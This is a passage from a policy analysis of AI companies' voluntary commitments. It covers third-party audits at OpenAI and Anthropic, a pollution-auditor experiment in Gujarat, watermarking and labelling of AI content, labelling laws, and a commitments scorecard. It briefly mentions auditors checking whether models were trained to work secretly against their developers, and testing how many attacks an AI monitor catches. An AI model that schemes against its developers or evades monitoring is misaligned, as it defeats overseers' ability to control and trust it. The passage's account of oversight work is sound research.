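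Other terms favour the assessors. OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, whose members do not run the company day to day, will receive the full, unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

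The four assessors are doing different jobs, and only some of them closely resemble audits. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. An auditor can confirm or refute claims like these. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will mostly report to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

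Overall, he judges that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work it was not forced to arrange, but that the result does not meet Altman's pledge. The second point seems hard to contest, because Transluce itself says its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy because it specifies no level of access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

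### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on what deep access can achieve is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI doing part of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Most of this work took place before the October announcement, so it is better evidence about deep access in general than about the particular terms in the table.

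Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. A well-specified task, such as fixing a defined bug, has a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. The estimate does not show that the models were improving twice as fast at open-ended work.

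Part of the evidence came from an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one line to Anthropic's scores before October 2025 and another to those after it, and found that the later scores rose 1.9 times as fast. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

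METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. Staff at Anthropic disagreed about the cause. One researcher described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring mattered most. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the result, which may be useless.

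#### The redactions

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It accepted that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. According to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

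Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting the report. If it has found a way to speed up research, publishing it would help every rival do the same and increase the danger METR was studying. But the case for hiding a discovery grows stronger the more it matters to the risk, so the public is likely to learn least about the discoveries it most needs to know about. A second outside body could read the unredacted report and check METR's interpretation without publishing anything. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly does this by sending the full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the committee is part of the same organisation.

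#### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

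METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends on a doubling. A reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was clearly below its threshold, when the company thought it might be above. METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

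At Anthropic's invitation, METR compared the company's public and private accounts of the speed-up and found that the public one sounded surer. No outsider could have found this without seeing both versions, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it. This is the strongest argument for the arrangement. Five days after METR published the finding, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced this disclosure, but a company about to sell shares to the public also has lawyers who worry about misleading investors.

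The objections are mostly about Anthropic's control over the review and its timing. METR's review came about three months after the report. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for access, although METR got more than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models. The most important limitation is that this was one assessment of one company by an evaluator that company had chosen. It shows that an invited evaluator can publish unwelcome findings, but not how often one would keep quiet, because those cases leave no trace. Measuring that would require a second team to check the first team's work.

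### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to send the regulator an audit every year. Each plant chose its own auditor, negotiated a fee and paid it. The auditor visited the plant, measured the pollution from its chimneys and drains, and wrote a report. A plant that disliked the report could hire someone else the next year.

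The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers drew lots to put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Four things changed for the 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- The auditors' pay came from a central pool. It was a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
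- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with those of the engineers.

The engineers also re-measured pollution at plants under the old rules, and the economists found that the usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (roughly, soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, as if many auditors had decided to pass the plant and then picked a plausible number.

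Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore probably came from the changed incentives rather than from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest average effect. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had been polluting most. Those plants were most at risk from an honest report, because the regulator could shut a factory down or cut off its water and electricity. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

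The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the re-checks, for example. It also took place in an industry where many auditors were doing routine work for low fees. METR's staff have reputations to protect and take no money from the companies, so there is no reason to expect them to invent results. The lesson for AI applies to the commercial auditors that the six companies may hire by 31 December, who will be in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors were under the old rules.

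#### What AI companies could copy

A central fund would be the easiest part to adopt. The six signatories could each pay into it, and someone other than the companies could use it to pay the auditors. This needs no law or new science. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $2 billion on evaluation, so money does not seem to be the obstacle. The fund would also give organisations such as METR income that does not depend on donors.

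Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and they specialise. SecureBio works on biological threats, for example, and Goodfire on the internal workings of neural networks. A company also has to trust its auditor with secrets worth billions, and would object to one chosen at random. As a compromise, the fund's managers could draw up a list of vetted auditors for each kind of risk and choose from it themselves, letting the company object only on grounds of security or a conflict of interest. The auditor would still no longer depend on the company for the job.

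Some of an AI auditor's findings could be re-checked, as pollution readings were in Gujarat. If an auditor reports that a monitoring system catches nine attacks in ten, a second team can run the same attacks, count how many are caught, and read a sample of the same logs. The company would have to keep the model and records unchanged and give the second team access to them. Other findings cannot be checked by repeating a measurement. METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up at Anthropic is a judgement about a cause, so a second team's estimate of 50 per cent would not show that METR had lied. Paying auditors for accuracy would make sense only for findings that a second team can measure again.

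AI companies cannot create a regulator themselves. In Gujarat, honest audit reports led to cleaner air because plant owners knew that the regulator would read them and what it could do in response. Under the White House accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. Several bills before Congress would make outside evaluation compulsory and give the government power to act on the results. Until one of them passes, better-designed audits could make the reports more truthful, but each company would still be free not to act on them.

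## Labelling AI-generated content

Anyone can check whether a company labels its AI-generated content by posting a picture from its image generator on a social network, whereas auditing the company's monitoring requires an invitation. Journalists and researchers have run these labelling tests since 2025, so the evidence about labelling is stronger than the evidence about most of the other commitments.

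The labelling promise in the 2023 White House commitments covered images and audio but not text. The companies also promised tools for checking whether an item came from their own systems. They promised nothing about the social networks where most people would see the images, although two of them, Google and Meta, own some of the largest.

### Three kinds of mark

A visible label is a word, logo or icon in the picture or next to it. Viewers can read it without software, but cropping can remove a label inside the picture, and saving the picture doesn't save a label that a website adds beside it. Companies also worry that customers dislike visible labels. OpenAI adds a visible mark to an image if the user asks for one, according to its *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*.

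Provenance metadata is a record inside the file. Image files have long had room for notes such as the date and the type of camera, and a generator can use that space to record that AI made the picture. Because anyone can edit an ordinary note, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, developed a standard for signed records. The group calls them Content Credentials. A generator creates one in four steps:

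1. It writes a short record of which tool made the image and that the tool used AI.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with the company's secret key and attaches a certificate, which shows that the matching public key belongs to the company.
4. It stores all of this in the image file.

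A program that checks the image works through the same material:

1. It looks for a record in the file and compares the certificate with a list of trusted issuers.
2. It uses the public key to test the signature, which no longer fits if someone has edited the record.
3. It computes the hash again, which no longer matches if someone has edited the picture.
4. If everything fits, it can display who signed the record and what they stated.

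An editing program that follows the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file accumulates a history. The signature proves who made a statement, but not that it is true. The bigger practical problem is that the whole record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the causes. A file that has lost its record looks like any other file without one.

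A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes several methods for images. One makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture. Another hides a pattern in the random noise that many image models start from and gradually turn into a picture. A detector given the pattern measures how closely an image matches it. Ordinary photographs match slightly by chance, so the developer has to choose a cut-off score for flagging an image as AI-generated. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer photographs but misses more AI images.

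The best-known watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Watermarks survive screenshots and similar changes better than metadata does, but they hold much less information. According to EBU (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's guide to detectors, heavy compression or editing can defeat SynthID, and people have built tools that they claim remove it. OpenAI now puts both C2PA metadata and SynthID on its images, so that one may survive if the other is lost.

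Finding any of these marks is much more informative than finding none. OpenAI's checking tool therefore gives no firm result when it finds no marks, because the picture might be a photograph, might have lost its marks, or might come from another company's generator.

### How a watermark works in text

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple way to watermark text during this process.

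At each step, a secret key and the previous token determine a random division of the vocabulary. A fraction γ of the tokens become "green" and the rest "red". The generator adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token before it picks. If green tokens would otherwise have had a probability of γ between them, their new probability is

γe^δ ÷ (γe^δ + 1 − γ).

With half the vocabulary green (γ = 0.5) and a bonus of 0.62, that comes to about 65 per cent. The reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can redo the divisions and count the green tokens. If a passage of T tokens contains s green ones, the test score is

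z = (s − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T),

which measures how far the count lies above the average for unmarked text, in standard deviations.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and 130 are green. Unmarked text would average 100, so z = 30 ÷ √50, or about 4.2. Human writing would score that high by chance less than once in 50,000 passages. A 40-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens has 26, so z = 6 ÷ √10, or about 1.9. About 4 per cent of human passages of that length would score at least that high, so a teacher who applied that cut-off to equally short answers from 100 students who wrote their own work would wrongly accuse about four of them.

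Anthropic uses a related method based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when "overcast" and "grey" would serve equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. The watermark replaces that number with one derived from the key and the preceding words, so it does not permanently favour particular words. The resulting pattern appears only where the model has a real choice. The model has little choice when it writes a line of code or the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, or when it is asked to correct only the punctuation.

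Some critics objected that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on labelling, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Google DeepMind had also tested its watermark on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. That test addresses the objection fairly directly, although Google has an interest in the result.

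Detecting a watermark in a text doesn't establish who wrote it. If a novelist has Claude translate a chapter, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though the story is entirely the novelist's. A person who thoroughly rewrites a watermarked text removes the watermark.

### One image, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to make a realistic picture of a flooded town and posts it on a social network. A viewer sees a label only if four steps work. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones have worked.

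| Step | How it can fail | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the image | The tool has no marking, or adds it only sometimes | 0.80 |
| The mark survives | A screenshot, an edit or the upload removes it | 0.70 |
| The platform reads the mark | It looks for a different kind | 0.60 |
| The platform displays a label | It uses the information internally, or puts the notice where few people look | 0.75 |

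The chance that the viewer sees a label is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75, or about 0.25, even though each step works more often than not. If the generator marked every image, the chance would rise only to 0.32. A company could therefore keep its 2023 promise in full and most viewers would still see no label. If every step worked 90 per cent of the time, viewers would see a label on just 66 per cent of the images.

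Different companies often control different steps, and each can truthfully blame another when labelling fails. In a 2025 test recorded in the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to several platforms. None kept the video's Content Credentials. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see the notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

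Platforms also have a commercial reason to neglect the last step. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A social network that labels AI content prominently may lose some of the attention it sells to advertisers.

### Tests of the generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's labelling duties applied. They asked each for at least two pictures, including a neutral one of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They saved the results as an ordinary user would, searched the files for metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors, and read the companies' documentation and code.

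Nineteen of the 50 generators (38 per cent) used some machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve used metadata and eight used a watermark. Google's Gemini was the only one that used both. Nine generators added a visible label, but five of them let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

Companies that offered their own model in their own app did much better, with eight out of ten marking their images. The sample includes apps from five companies that signed the White House pledge (Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI), and all five marked their images. Midjourney, Runway, Ideogram and xAI had not signed it but marked theirs too. The pledge may have helped, or large developers may have had their own reasons. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that one reason is to avoid training future models on AI-generated pictures by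 mistake, which can make the models worse.

Marks often disappeared when another company used the model. Stability AI's own app added a watermark, but one of its models produced unmarked images when the researchers ran it through Hugging Face. The 38 per cent may be slightly too low, because the researchers could not detect a secret watermark that a company had not disclosed. Still, a pledge by the largest companies does not cover small apps whose makers have signed nothing, and many people use those apps.

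### Tests of the platforms

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, audited how well platforms label AI-generated content in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, with 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

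The audit's second round, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) helps explain these figures. IPTC is a standards body for the news industry, and its metadata format is older than C2PA's. Meta's generator used the older format, while Google's and OpenAI's used C2PA. LinkedIn read only C2PA, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not handle Google's more complex version of C2PA. LinkedIn and Pinterest thus each recognised two of the three generators, which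 would produce a score of about 67 per cent if the generators supplied similar numbers of items. Instagram apparently read the older format but not C2PA, even though Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee.

These failures involved files that already carried a mark, and the platforms could fix them with ordinary engineering. IPTC recommends that generators write both formats. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. IPTC promotes such standards, but the results support him, since LinkedIn's perfect score on two of the generators shows that a platform can label marked files reliably.

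Indicator posted fresh files from well-known generators, which should be the easiest to label. A person trying to deceive voters would probably use a tool that adds no marks, or remove the marks. The audits therefore overstate how well labels work against deliberate deception, but are a better guide to how well they work on ordinary posts.

### The Munich election accord

The Munich election accord of February 2024 addressed deliberate deception, including realistic fake audio, images and video of candidates and election officials, and false information on how to vote. The signatories promised to develop tools for marking and detecting such content, look for it on their platforms, respond appropriately when they found it, and tell the public about their policies. They did not promise to label or remove any particular kind of fake. Each company would follow its "own policies and practices",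 as Google later put it.

On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories to ask what specific actions they had taken on each numbered commitment. It gave them until mid-January to reply. It also asked companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments what they had done to meet those.

The replies varied widely. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon twelve days after the deadline, described invisible watermarks in the company's image and video models and C2PA metadata in the image model, but did not mention elections. The chip designer Arm sent one paragraph about its work with C2PA. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered within hours and referred to an update on elections it had published in October. Google referred the Center to an existing progress report on the accord, then addressed the White House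 commitments one by one. It said it had extended SynthID to text and video from Gemini and now required advertisers to disclose altered material in election advertisements.

Google also listed signing the Munich accord as an achievement on labelling, and signing the Seoul commitments as one on sharing information. A company can build up an impressive record by citing each new pledge as evidence that it kept the last one.

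The Brennan Center told companies that it would use their written answers and earlier statements to judge whether they had kept their commitments. This method can establish what a company says it has built, but not whether a faked speech by a candidate would have carried a label when a voter saw it. Neither Amazon nor Arm offered any figures on that. The White House study by Wang and colleagues has the same problem, since it gave high marks for labelling based on what companies disclosed rather than what viewers saw.

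### Three labelling laws

China, the European Union and California have since made some of this compulsory. The laws differ most in what they require of platforms.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden mark | Required in the file's metadata | Required in a machine-readable form | Required from generators with over a million monthly users |
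| Visible label | Required where content could mislead the public | Required from organisations that publish deepfakes, and for some text | Generators must offer users the option |
| Text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Duty on platforms | To check files for marks and label what they find | None in Article 50 | From 2027 |

China's Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies issued the most complete set of rules. Platforms must check every file that users upload for a hidden mark. If a platform finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content. The rules therefore cover all four steps in the table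 of invented probabilities. One notable exception is that a user can ask a generator for a version without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility and the company keeps a record for at least six months.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which offer AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must put a hidden mark in their systems' output. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A private individual who posts a deepfake of a flooded town for fun is not a deployer, so Article 50 requires the hidden mark but no visible label.

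A code of practice published in June 2026 describes one way to comply. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that the code calls for at least two layers of marking on most content, signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. Plain text needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that fits the description. Signatories also promise to leave existing marks in place where they can and to give the public a free way to check content.

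A fact-checker may now have to try one company's detector after another. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to provide a shared way of finding the right one. Some companies are already converging on the same watermark, SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners on it.

The European Commission confirms that this code, like the EU's code for general-purpose models, is optional and helps signatories demonstrate compliance. Article 50 itself is mandatory, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, 103 of them for the part on marking (European Commission, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed that part. Midjourney and xAI are not on the list of signatories, but the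 legal duty also applies to them.

California's law has a narrower scope but requires more of the companies it covers. The California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires companies with large AI generators to offer the public a free detection tool. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that further duties for large platforms, sites that host AI systems and makers of recording devices will follow in 2027 and 2028. The platform duties address the failures that Indicator found, but they may change. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reported that legislators were already considering amending several of the law's requirements.

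### Whether companies marked more once the law applied

Text watermarking provides the clearest evidence that the law changed what companies did. The 2023 promise did not cover text, and companies gain little commercially from watermarking it. Anthropic says it introduced a watermark to comply with the AI Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists support even for older models such as Claude Opus 3, though changing certain settings can make the watermark unreliable on some of them. OpenAI also cited the AI Act when it extended its marking to text in October, but it did so only in the EU.

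For images and audio, it is harder to tell what the law changed, because companies were already adding labels. OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata in 2024, added SynthID to images in May 2026 and extended it to audio on 31 July, two days before the duties began. The platforms' scores also rose between October 2025 and March 2026, as the EU and California laws approached. Companies may have been preparing for the laws, responding to bad publicity or finishing work they had already planned. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's Act, told Indicator that its March results showed voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That goes too far, since four of the five platforms had improved, but the best of them still missed a third of the items nearly three years after the White House pledge.

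Early compliance with the duty to provide a detector was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 companies whose products had more than a million monthly visitors. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of them appeared to have no public detector of their own, apparently in breach of the law. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator. A Reuters test in July, which the EBU describes, had found that Meta's new detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

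August was early to judge, since a good detector can take more than a few weeks to build, although California had passed its law almost two years before. The EU's deadline for older systems did not pass until 2 December 2026. Finding out whether marking has risen overall would require repeating the test of 50 generators with the same apps and the same two prompts. The results for small apps would be the most interesting, because the big developers were mostly marking their images before any of these duties applied.

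### What labels do to viewers

A label that reaches the viewer can still mislead. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by AI, with or without the label "AI-generated".

In experiments, labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when it was true or a person had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants assumed the AI label meant that AI had written the whole item without human supervision, and they became less sceptical when the researchers told them it did not. The effect could differ for photographs, where viewers may care more about whether the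 event happened at all. Still, the experiments suggest that a label can unfairly damage an honest charity that uses AI to illustrate a true story.

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), using fact-checkers' warnings instead of AI labels. In their first experiment, with 5,271 participants, one group saw warnings on some false headlines but not others, while a comparison group saw no warnings. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But the first group rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than the comparison group did, presumably because they took the lack of a warning to mean that someone had checked the headline.

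AI labels could plausibly have the same effect, and it would be worst where labelling is patchy but viewers trust it. A feed might contain 100 realistic pictures, 40 of them AI-generated. If only a quarter of those 40 are labelled, as in the invented example of the flooded town, 30 of the 90 unlabelled pictures are AI-generated, or one in three. A viewer who believes that 90 per cent of AI pictures are labelled would expect only 4 among 64 unlabelled pictures, or one in sixteen, and would therefore be far too trusting of an unlabelled fake.

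Pennycook and colleagues also removed the effect by marking some of the accurate headlines as "true". Participants then no longer treated an unmarked headline as one that someone had checked. The nearest equivalent for pictures is to mark real photographs as well as artificial ones. Camera makers already use C2PA to record where a photograph came from, but those records help viewers only if platforms keep and display them.

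## Scorecards: how far companies have kept their promises

A scorecard is a study that grades companies against a list of promises or good practices. Most of the promises other than labelling concern what happens inside a company, so researchers have to judge whether a company kept them mainly from what it publishes. The most thorough scorecard on the 2023 White House commitments is by Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford.

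### Turning a vague promise into a test

The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the White House text. With sixteen signatories, that meant 480 judgements. They accepted only evidence that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. They read each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, then used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed.

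Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 judgements, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and all four researchers then discussed the rest. Two people each answering "yes" at random about half the time would agree on about half the judgements, so 75.6 per cent is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which seems fair.

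The White House text includes a promise to empower "trust and safety teams" but doesn't define such a team or what would empower it, so Wang and colleagues had to set their own test. A company passes if its documents name a trust and safety team and show that the team has enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, but failed because it did not show that it had empowered a team. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but failed because the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

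OpenAI could reasonably object that a committee with a say over launches matters more than a team with the right name. Yes-or-no scoring requires a cutoff, but the researchers published their criteria and their reasons for every score, so critics can choose a different cutoff and recalculate the scores.

The companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. The White House text lets a company do this by setting up a new bounty or prize, or by adding its AI systems to a bounty it already runs. The researchers scored these options as two separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which each chose one, as the text allows, scored only 50 per cent. The sixteen companies averaged 34 per cent on this promise, but eight of them kept it if either option is enough.

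### The results

The paper by Wang and colleagues exists in several versions, and its figures differ slightly. This section uses the averages from the results section of the version in the proceedings of the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, which are 53.3 per cent overall and 22.9 per cent for protecting model weights. The abstract of that version gives 54 and 17 per cent, and the conference's web page gives 52 per cent overall.

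Much of the confusion comes from Palantir's scores. The researchers believed that Palantir did not develop frontier models, so they passed it by default on all three indicators for protecting model weights. Those passes raise Palantir's overall score from 37 to 47 per cent, and the sixteen companies' average for protecting weights from 17 to 22.9 per cent. The paper's text gives Palantir 37 per cent, but the published averages are consistent only with 47.

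OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic followed with 80 per cent, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the other companies had signed at least fifteen months before.

| Promise | Average score (per cent) | A detail behind the score |
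|---|---|---|
| Labelling images and audio | 92 | Half the companies passed because they make neither |
| Public reports on models | 64 | All 16 described what their models can do; 5 reported tests for severe dangers |
| Research on harms to society | 55 | 2 showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
| Sharing information | 53 | All 16 had joined a suitable forum; 2 shared non-public information with the government |
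| Red-teaming | 35 | 2 covered every danger on the White House list |
| Helping with large social problems | 35 | Nobody passed on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34 | 8 showed no qualifying scheme |
| Protecting model weights | 23 | Anthropic alone described a programme against disloyal staff |

The row on public reports shows that every company described its model's abilities, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. Companies promised to report both, but they have produced far more reports on abilities, which they had a commercial reason to publish anyway because such reports are also good advertising.

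The 92 per cent average for labelling is misleading because Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI received full marks for having no flagship model that made images or audio. The eight companies that did have such models averaged about 84 per cent, and one of them, Apple, scored zero. That average is still the best result for any promise, but it also includes some marks given by default. Amazon, for example, passed the audio indicator because its flagship model did not produce audio.

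These default passes also raise the overall average. Without the eight companies' labelling marks and Palantir's marks for weights, 221 of the remaining 445 judgements are passes, or just under 50 per cent. The difference is small, but it changes whether the overall result is reported as just over or just under half.

The low score for protecting weights is harder to interpret. The three indicators are whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, looks for disloyal staff and limits access to people who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and no company that develops its own models met all three. Meta scored zero, but its flagship was Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Meta had promised to protect weights only until release, so its security before then mattered much less than OpenAI's.

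### Good practice that nobody can see

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three indicators for securing model weights. The other companies could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

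Some scores may also be too high, because the researchers took companies at their word and gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

Companies' own accounts of their record were even more generous. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing documents about its models. The researchers counted these as public reports, but wanted evidence that Meta also shared information that was not public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, without saying that the bounty covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, which gives critics specific claims to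 check. The page does not prove that Anthropic kept all its commitments.

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the replies contained more evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and rewarding outside reports. The two studies largely agree, but both rely on what companies chose to say about themselves, so their agreement does little to confirm that those accounts were complete and accurate.

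### Keeping a promise and changing because of it

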